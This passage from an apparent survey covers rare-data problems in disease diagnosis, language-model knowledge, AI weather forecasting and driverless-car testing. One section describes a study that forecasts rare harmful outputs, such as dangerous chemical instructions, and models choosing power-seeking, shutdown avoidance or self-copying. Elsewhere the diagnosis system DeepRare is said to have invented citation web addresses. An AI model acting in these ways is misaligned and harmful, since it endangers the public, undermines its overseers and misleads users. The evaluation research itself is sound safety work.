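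Private hospital records are less vulnerable. On 975 patients from the Shanghai hospital, DeepRare was right 58% of the time, compared with 42% for its language model alone. Zhao and colleagues tested the system on recent patients and put only older ones in the case bank, which is how a hospital would use it. This gain of 16 percentage points is probably a better guide to what knowledge adds than the much larger gains on published cases.

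The SHEPHERD study tested for leakage by comparing the model's performance on patients from different years. If the knowledge graph already contained the answers for older cases, the model should do worse on recent ones, but there was no significant difference. This evidence is limited because the Undiagnosed Diseases Network had evaluated most of the patients between 2016 and 2018.

Curated knowledge is also thinnest for the diseases that doctors know least about. Researchers discover around 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, so every database is somewhat out of date. For patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an average of only 28% of symptoms had a documented link to the gene responsible. SHEPHERD can follow indirect links, for example through a related gene. When it ranked the genes on the experts' short lists, it put the right gene in the top five for 78% of patients whose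 symptoms were more than two links away from that gene, compared with 85% of all patients. Picking five of 13 genes at random would include the right one about 38% of the time. But for patients whose gene was new to medicine, one of the older programs did slightly better than SHEPHERD.

Because of such gaps, *Phenotype-first patient matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations* (Cooperstein, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does not use documented links between genes and symptoms. SimPheny looks for diagnosed patients whose symptoms are similar to a new patient's and checks whether the genes that caused their diseases are among the new patient's candidate genes. It can use a single earlier patient before any curator has documented the link, but it cannot suggest a gene that has never caused a disease in its reference group.

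### Obscure facts in language models

Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum error rate for facts seen once. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy on trivia questions changes as a fact appears in more documents. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

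The document count is a crude measure, since only a third of the documents the researchers sampled contained enough information to answer the question. People who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which counts against the idea that obscure questions are simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice to test whether the documents caused the difference. Before the second run, they chose 100 questions at each level of coverage and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had seldom answered them correctly either.

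Collecting more text of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. The researchers extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ parameters, roughly 6,000 to 6 million times as many as BLOOM, to answer obscure questions as well as people who had the text in front of them. The forecast assumes that nothing improves except size, so it is a poor guide to later models, whose developers have also changed the training data and methods.

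Retrieval had a much larger effect. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply, and the models now did best on the most obscure questions, as people had. In a more realistic test, a keyword search picked three paragraphs for each question, which also improved accuracy at every level of coverage, and most for rare facts. However, the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph when a fact was obscure.

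A model that looks up a fact doesn't have to remember it, so the number of times the fact appeared in training matters much less. One document is enough if the search finds it and the document is correct. Looking facts up can help a lot with rare diseases. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used tools and averaged 56% on the seven public datasets, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 33% without them.

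*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that larger models and datasets have improved average performance, but that models still fail persistently on facts that are rare, specialised, or specific to a culture or time. An average score can hide these failures because most test questions concern well-documented facts.

Retrieval can also introduce errors. Across 180 patients' cases, physicians judged 95.4% of DeepRare's references accurate. Some of the others were web addresses the system had invented when it had no real source. DeepRare now tests whether each address works, which catches invented addresses but not real pages that are irrelevant.

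### Forecasting rare model behaviour

Data on a language model's behaviour can be sparse too. Before releasing a model, a developer might test it on 1,000 requests for dangerous information and see it refuse every time. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 333, and users may send billions of requests a day. No database lists such failures, so the developer needs another way to learn about any the test missed.

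Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request by estimating the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording one refusal. A model's answers vary at random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They can estimate the probability by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. They then look at how the probability of unwanted behaviour rises among the riskiest requests.

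Let Q(n) be the level of risk that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The logarithm has halved, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability. If the pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will have at least a 10% chance and one in 100,000 at least a 32% chance. An ordinary test of 1,000 requests, with one answer to each, would probably have found nothing.

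The formula comes from extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities and then in effect set γ, which controls how quickly large values become rare, to zero. The test contains no requests as extreme as those in the forecast, so this assumption compensates for the missing data, as an expert's prior does elsewhere.

Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000.

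Some of the other forecasts must have been far off, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test requests, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

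These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each request and searched them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

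Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They gave the model multiple-choice questions and varied the instructions that set it up as, say, a medical or sales assistant. When no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, their forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it would do in less artificial situations.

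Many requests can carry a high total risk even if each is very unlikely to succeed. If each of 90,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%. A developer therefore has to forecast both the combined risk and the risk from the worst request, and Jones and colleagues' method can do both.

The forecasts were checked for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. A real deployment could be millions of times larger, and nobody can easily generate enough requests to check whether the pattern holds that far. The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, but attackers who study the model will invent new kinds of request, and ordinary users will find new uses for it. If the test could never have included the dangerous kinds of request,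 they are absent rather than sparse, and the ten riskiest requests in the test may be of no use in predicting them.

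## Experiments on weather beyond the training record

Weather researchers can know exactly what their training data lack, unlike developers testing a language model. They can delete one kind of storm from the data and then compare the forecasts with storms that really happened.

Traditional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten these programs on most standard scores. Most of the networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A typical network takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast days ahead. The equations of motion still apply when a temperature passes the highest value on record, but a network has learned only from values up to that record.

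### Removing the strongest cyclones

For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on different parts of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From one version's training data, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the training data. They then tested each version on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, their threshold for Category 5.

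| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, but all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| No strong cyclones anywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific, or none in the North Atlantic | Every storm tested in that ocean intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

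The team trained five copies of each version from different random starting values and ran each copy from 51 slightly different estimates of the weather, so each version produced 255 forecasts per storm. Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, is a typical case. Almost all the forecasts from the version trained on all the data reached Category 5, about a day late. The version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first in every forecast, and its central pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. Even when the starting storm was already stronger than any cyclone in the training data, this version predicted that it would weaken.

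Standard tests would not have exposed this fault. The version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The model's training data did contain pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but those storms didn't help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in physics. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and often combine low pressure with light winds. The model had therefore learned from equally low pressures, but not from the pattern of wind and moisture that surrounds them in a tropical cyclone.

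Cyclones in the Atlantic and the Pacific share the same physics, so examples from one ocean helped in the other. The model could instead have learned separate rules for each ocean, because its inputs indirectly reveal location. The transfer was incomplete, and the version trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones matched the full version on only three of the 13 storms there, perhaps because that region had supplied about half of the strong-cyclone data. The training data for this version still covered both strong cyclones and the Western Pacific, but not the two together, so the task resembled recognizing a zebra by stripes learned from tigers.

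In real cyclones, wind speed and pressure are in a known balance above the lowest layer of air. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre whether or not the training data included strong cyclones, so the broken balance can't explain why one version failed and the other succeeded. Adding this physical law to the training objective therefore might not have fixed the version that failed.

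These experiments cover one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because newer models take much more computing power to train. They expect other models that learn in the same way to have the same limitation, but they haven't shown it.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). ERA5 shows a lower figure because it describes larger areas. Averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide around the city, rainfall peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for that square in the training data.

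*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three newer AI models had forecast the storm. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the European weather centre ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm. The third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The case shows that AI models could predict values far beyond the local record, but not that they were better than physics-based models, since ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

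The training data included many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, the researchers trained it further on altered data, in which no such storm outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had learned from storms in other regions, a process they call translocation, rather than extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai.

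This test is harder to interpret than the cyclone experiment because the researchers kept the heavy storms but gave them false rainfall totals, which taught the model that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. Even a model that could extrapolate might have learned this. The drop shows that rainfall elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai, but not that the model would have failed if the heavy storms had been missing.

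GraphCast also underestimated heavy rain that was within the range of its training data. It predicted only 30 to 60 mm for five storms that brought 90 to 100 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing. A model that forecasts a small patch of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where it forecast the rain and again where the rain fell, so it scores better by spreading the rain thinly over a wide area. A forecast that is too weak therefore doesn't prove that a model can't go beyond its training data.

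### The case against AI forecasts of records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) replaced case studies with a global test. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed in a grid cell went beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. For 2020, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer independent events.

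Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (the interval between a forecast and the weather it predicts). The AI models predicted too few records. Their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the previous record. Zhang and colleagues say the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap, and they see this as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

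### Why a forecast of the average misses extremes

In October 2026, two groups disputed that interpretation. Their main objection is that each of these AI models gives a single forecast, trained to be close to the average of all the ways the weather might develop. Even a perfect forecast of this kind will be too low on days that turn out to be extreme.

Suppose the same weather pattern occurs on 100 mornings, and nothing measurable distinguishes the hotter days from the cooler ones. The temperature reaches 36°C on 10 of the days, 37°C on 20, 38°C on 40, 39°C on 20 and 40°C on 10. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 38°C every time. If the old record is 38.5°C, 30 of the days break it. Those days average 39.3°C, so the forecast is on average 1.3 degrees too low. On the 10 days that beat the record by more than a degree, it is 2 degrees too low. The error grows with the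 margin, as Zhang and colleagues found, even though 38°C was the best single forecast possible.

The example doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same records. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can produce an afternoon of 40°C. But without extra information it is as likely to do so on days that stay cool, and over the 30 record days it too would average 38°C. Choosing days by their outcome therefore doesn't favour HRES in the example, although Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that it favours a forecast of this kind. They also report that on record days HRES was hotter than the average of ECMWF's other physics-based forecasts more than 80% of the time, compared with about half by chance. HRES must therefore have had better information or a tendency to forecast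 higher temperatures, so the choice of days can't fully explain its better results.

A fairer test uses an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each show one way the weather could develop. In the example, 30% of the members of an ideal ensemble would exceed the record. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't, so a lower score is better.

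| Forecast chance of a record | Score on the 30 record days | Score on the other 70 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% (exaggerated) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Anyone who looked only at record days would prefer the exaggerated forecast, so both October papers base their main comparisons on all days.

### AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They used a score that covers both the chance of a record and its severity, and took the existing records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021. The table shows how much the AI ensembles improved on the physics-based one. "Far beyond the record" means beyond it by at least two standard deviations of the local monthly extremes.

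| | Any record, 2 days ahead | Any record, 10 days ahead | Far beyond the record, 2 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 2–10% | 55–62% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 9–17% | 20–42% |

Little evidence supports the AI ensembles' growing advantage on extreme heat, although it looks like the opposite of a cap. Only 28 cases of heat went that far beyond the record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI ensembles gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, Google's WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on an ordinary ensemble score. The results for cold are more convincing, because all four AI ensembles also did better on the 203 cases of extreme cold that occurred.

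Wind records were harder for the AI ensembles. In forecasts two days ahead, three of the four were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of Google's GenCast, was 29% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the physics-based ensemble at every lead time, regardless of how far the wind exceeded the record.

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, up to five days ahead and on a finer grid. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. Three days ahead, the two models' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record-breaking temperatures were higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature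 exceeded every physics-based forecast made 36 hours ahead and every one made 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the true value.

A forecaster can reduce such misses by predicting extremes more often, so Wessel and colleagues also compared the number of records predicted with the number broken. The two were nearly equal for both AI ensembles, but records were broken about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted. They then corrected that ensemble statistically, using its errors from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles did, but it predicted too many, and its Brier score improved by only 14%.

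### Disagreement about which records fell

Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the physics-based ensemble predicts extreme heat far too often, but Wessel and colleagues report that it predicts record heat too rarely. The two studies looked at different degrees of extremity and used different estimates of the actual weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, and Wessel and colleagues ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat on Wessel and colleagues' grid and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both.

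The choice of reference data can change which model scores best. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting whether a heat record would fall three days ahead, but worse at three and a half days. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the operational analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally fell behind on ordinary heat records but were mostly ahead again on more extreme ones. Each AI model scores best against the kind of data it was trained on, which suggests that it has also learned that data's quirks.

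Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES two days ahead when forecasts were checked against ERA5, but larger errors when they were checked against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors in both checks. The case against the single-forecast AI models is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after the same statistical recalibration, single AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES did.

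Wessel and colleagues compared the ensembles with readings from 5,778 weather stations. These readings are a more independent check because none of the AI models had trained on them directly, although ERA5 and the operational analysis both draw on them. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble on station heat records and WeatherGen was 7% better. At three and a half days, the figures were 19% and 16%. This is probably the best evidence that the AI advantage on record heat is real, but it covers a single year. The AI ensembles also missed half of the station records entirely, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

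Heat is also an easy case, because temperature varies smoothly and provides many examples. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI ensembles can forecast cyclones or extreme rainfall beyond the historical record. Individual cases are encouraging but can't settle the question. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) describes two days of exceptional rain in August 2025. AI models predicted roughly the right amount, while ECMWF's physics-based model predicted less than 100 mm a day near the city.

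### A more cautious review, and hybrid forecasts

A month after the two replies, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) still concluded in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that physics-based models generally do best on record-breaking events. Their review covers 73 papers from a search of journal literature on 30 October 2026. It excludes preprints, so it doesn't assess the two October papers. Only a handful of the 73 explicitly address record-breaking events, and almost all of those test single forecasts. The most comprehensive is Zhang and colleagues' study.

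The review therefore does not refute the evidence on ensembles. Messori and colleagues call the published results for AI ensembles promising, but note that many come from the models' own developers and that none systematically tests forecasts of record-breaking weather. They also mention contrasting results not published in journals. Waiting for peer review is reasonable for a review article, but the field moves so fast that the verdict mostly describes an older generation of models.

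The collected case studies show, more specifically, that AI models can predict an extreme event's position well but not its intensity. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and the temperature fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but they didn't reproduce how sharply the temperature changed. GraphCast placed the record rainfall in China's Henan province in July 2021 more accurately than HRES, but underestimated the total by more than HRES did.

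Hybrid systems try to combine these strengths, and Messori and colleagues find that they deliver some of the largest and most consistent gains. In the most common design, a machine-learning model corrects the output of a physics-based model. During the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, this cut temperature errors by 48% and wind-speed errors by 29% over mountainous terrain. In another design, an AI model predicts the large-scale weather and a physics-based model fills in the detail. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, forecasts of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall were useful up to three days ahead when a physics-based global model supplied the conditions at the edges of a regional one, and up to eight and a half days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied them instead.

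Most of these studies compare the hybrid only with the physics-based model, so they don't show that it beats the best AI model. In Wessel and colleagues' test, the corrected physics-based ensemble still performed worse than both AI ensembles. There is some evidence that a hybrid can beat an AI model at forecasts several weeks ahead. In a real-time competition that ECMWF ran in 2025, a system that corrected both a physics-based model and AIFS beat six operational centres and AIFS itself.

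### Using climate models to estimate unprecedented rainfall

Designers of flood defences need to know how likely a month of unprecedented rainfall is in the coming years, and a short record of past rainfall is a poor guide. In the winter of 2013/14, storms brought record rainfall to south-east England, and the clean-up in the Thames valley cost more than £1 billion.

In *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) used a method called UNSEEN ("unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles"). They started a physics-based climate model many times from observed conditions and let each run develop freely. According to the Met Office's *Predicting extreme weather*, this produced a hundred times as much simulated weather as observed weather. The runs cover the climate of 1981 to 2015, so they include weather that could have happened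 in those years but didn't.

Thompson and colleagues counted the simulated months that exceeded the observed record and estimated a 7% chance that south-east England would break its monthly rainfall record in any given winter. They estimated a 34% chance that at least one of several regions in England and Wales would break its own. If winters are independent and the records to beat stay the same, the chance over ten winters is 52% for the south-east and 98% for at least one region. The UK government used the method in its National Flood Resilience Review.

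The large number of runs makes the estimate precise. A hundred times the 35 years from 1981 to 2015 is 3,500 winters, in which an event with a 7% chance would occur about 245 times. By the square-root rule, the relative error is about 6%. More runs don't reduce the climate model's errors, so Thompson and colleagues checked that the simulated monthly totals resembled the observed ones in their average, spread and distribution shape, although they couldn't check this for months wetter than any on record.

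A climate model generates storms from the physics of the atmosphere and ocean, so, unlike the simulations of a jammed valve, it also gives an estimate of how often the event occurs.

Learned models could generate such runs with far less computation, but Sun and colleagues warn that these models may be unreliable for events stronger than any in their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) provides some evidence against this. The researchers trained a rainfall generator called StormGen without the 96 most extreme combinations of storm duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still produced many storms in the excluded range. However, the researchers gave it the opening rainfall of each withheld storm and set it to generate an extreme one. The test therefore shows that StormGen can produce such storms, but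 not that it would produce them as often as they occur in nature.

### When absent weather has to be simulated

The weather experiments suggest that engineers do not always need to follow Sheth and Thirunarayan's proposal to specify or simulate conditions that have never occurred. GraphCast and AIFS forecast rainfall in Dubai far above the local record, although nobody had specified or simulated such a storm for them. This was apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere, so data from other places can be enough when a condition is new to only one place.

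Most of the heat records of 2022 didn't require a new kind of weather either. A day slightly hotter than any on record can still lie within the support. The success of AI ensembles on such days matters in practice, but it doesn't show that they could forecast a kind of event missing from the whole training record. The cyclone experiment tested that directly, and the model failed. The 2021 claim is still plausible for such events.

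Simulation also contributed to the successes. ERA5 uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations, so the AI models learned from partly simulated data. Most of these models also start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions made the same way, although there are now the first models that work directly from observations.

Researchers have tested the remedy recommended in the 2021 claim less than the failure it is meant to fix. Messori and colleagues describe training on simulations of warmer climates as largely untested for forecasts of extremes. Sun and colleagues suggest adding physically simulated cyclones to the training data, but caution that researchers would first need to work out how to insert these storms into realistic global weather without causing the model to make physically impossible forecasts.

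## Deployed driverless cars and simulated road conditions

Developers of driverless cars have relied on simulation for years, whereas weather researchers have barely begun to train forecasting models on simulated extremes. Sheth and Thirunarayan also used these cars as their example of absent data. Accident reports and recall filings now describe some of the cars' failures. In several of these failures, how the software handled the information it had seems to have mattered more than a lack of data.

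### The 2018 death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber driverless test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The operator behind the wheel, who was meant to take over in an emergency, was streaming a video on her phone. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The board also found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

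Uber's software sorted each object it detected into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still infer from their movement that they were crossing the road, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded its record of her past positions at each switch. Until the last moments, it predicted either that she was standing still or that she would travel along the next lane.

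The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. That was early enough to stop, since the hardest braking Uber allowed would have stopped the car from 44 mph in about 28 metres, or 41 if the brakes came on as gradually as Uber's rules required. But the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, from little more than 20 metres away. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. Even then it didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if this would prevent a collision altogether. The car hit her at 39 mph.

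Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the investigators that they occasionally met people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings. The company trained operators to expect such pedestrians, but nobody had put this expert knowledge into the software.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to predict jaywalking and remember an object's past positions. When the company simulated the accident, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided her. One replay of a known accident is weak evidence that the software would avoid others, but it suggests that engineers could have simulated the condition beforehand if somebody had thought of it.

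### How engineers list conditions in advance

In 2022, four years after the crash, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, which carmakers can use to find such gaps (ISO, 2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the specification is incomplete or the system doesn't perform well enough. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
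|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers change the design or restrict where the car drives, then test the result | Engineers confirm that the car behaves safely |
| Unknown | Engineers search for these scenarios and estimate how likely the car is to meet one | Engineers need not act, but can't yet tell these from the hazardous ones |

ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says a developer has to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of it meeting unknown, unsafe ones is low enough.

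A scenario is "known" here if engineers have thought of it, whether or not it appears in the data. A tornado is a known scenario even if no driverless car has recorded one. Conversely, the specification may leave out people crossing between junctions even though a fleet has recorded many of them.

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for hazardous scenarios. For each of the car's functions, they ask how it could fail and then look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that would cause the failure. For example, the function that predicts where pedestrians will walk could fail if the software doesn't recognise a pedestrian, and a triggering condition might be a bicycle that hides part of the person's outline. Unlike a fault tree, this analysis starts from a function and works forward to the harm, but it too can include only the causes that somebody thinks of.

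The Good–Turing method estimates how often a fleet will meet kinds of hazardous scenario it has not met before. If a fleet drives a million miles and meets ten kinds exactly once each, it should meet a new kind about once every 100,000 miles. The estimate no longer applies once the fleet starts driving on freeways or in another city.

Once engineers have identified a condition, they need many versions of it to test. *Scenic* (2020) introduces a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes, so each run produces a different scene. For example, an engineer could place a pedestrian at a random distance between 20 and 60 metres ahead, on either side of the road, walking out from behind a parked van at 1 to 2 metres per second.

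The ranges in such a program are a form of expert knowledge. If they include pedestrians only at crossings, no number of runs will reproduce the Tempe accident. Engineers often choose the probabilities too, so the share of runs that end in a crash may not match the car's crash rate on real roads.

### Training simulated traffic to be dangerous

Crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as they are on the road. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous encounters more often (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). They used importance sampling to correct the resulting crash rate.

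The simulation started with cars that behaved like drivers in large sets of recorded traffic. Every tenth of a second, each car chose one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. A neural network then learned when, and with what probability, the car that posed the greatest threat should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The other cars continued to behave naturally.

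The training itself suffered from sparse data, because most moments on the road involve no danger and the network learns nothing about crashes from them. Feng and colleagues removed these moments and joined the remaining ones together. In one experiment, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. An otherwise identical network trained on all the time steps made no progress.

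Each crash was weighted by dividing every simulated action's probability in natural traffic by its probability in the trained traffic, then multiplying these ratios over the whole run. On a two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre runs in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate matched the natural rate of about 1.6 crashes per ten million runs, within the precision of the test.

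The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
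| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two tests, a real car drove around a track while its software reacted to simulated traffic. This setup lets engineers provoke collisions without wrecking the car.

A badly designed accelerated test can make a driverless car look safer than it is. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on encounters that its own current behaviour produced, the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate, even though a rise in crashes during training had suggested that the method was working. They estimated the rate correctly when they generated the training encounters with a fixed set of probabilities instead.

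Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with those from the simulation of natural traffic. If that simulation is unrealistic, the accelerated test's estimates will be wrong too. The simulation also varies only the movement of vehicles and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that sorts driving conditions into six layers, including weather and temporary changes to the road, but their experiments covered neither of these, so they couldn't have revealed how a car would handle a flood or a construction zone. They suggest that researchers could add such layers by collecting more recordings and drawing on domain knowledge.

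### A simulator that learned from video

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a simulator in February 2026 that covers many more kinds of condition. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce what a Waymo car's own sensors would record, both camera images and lidar data. (Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses.)

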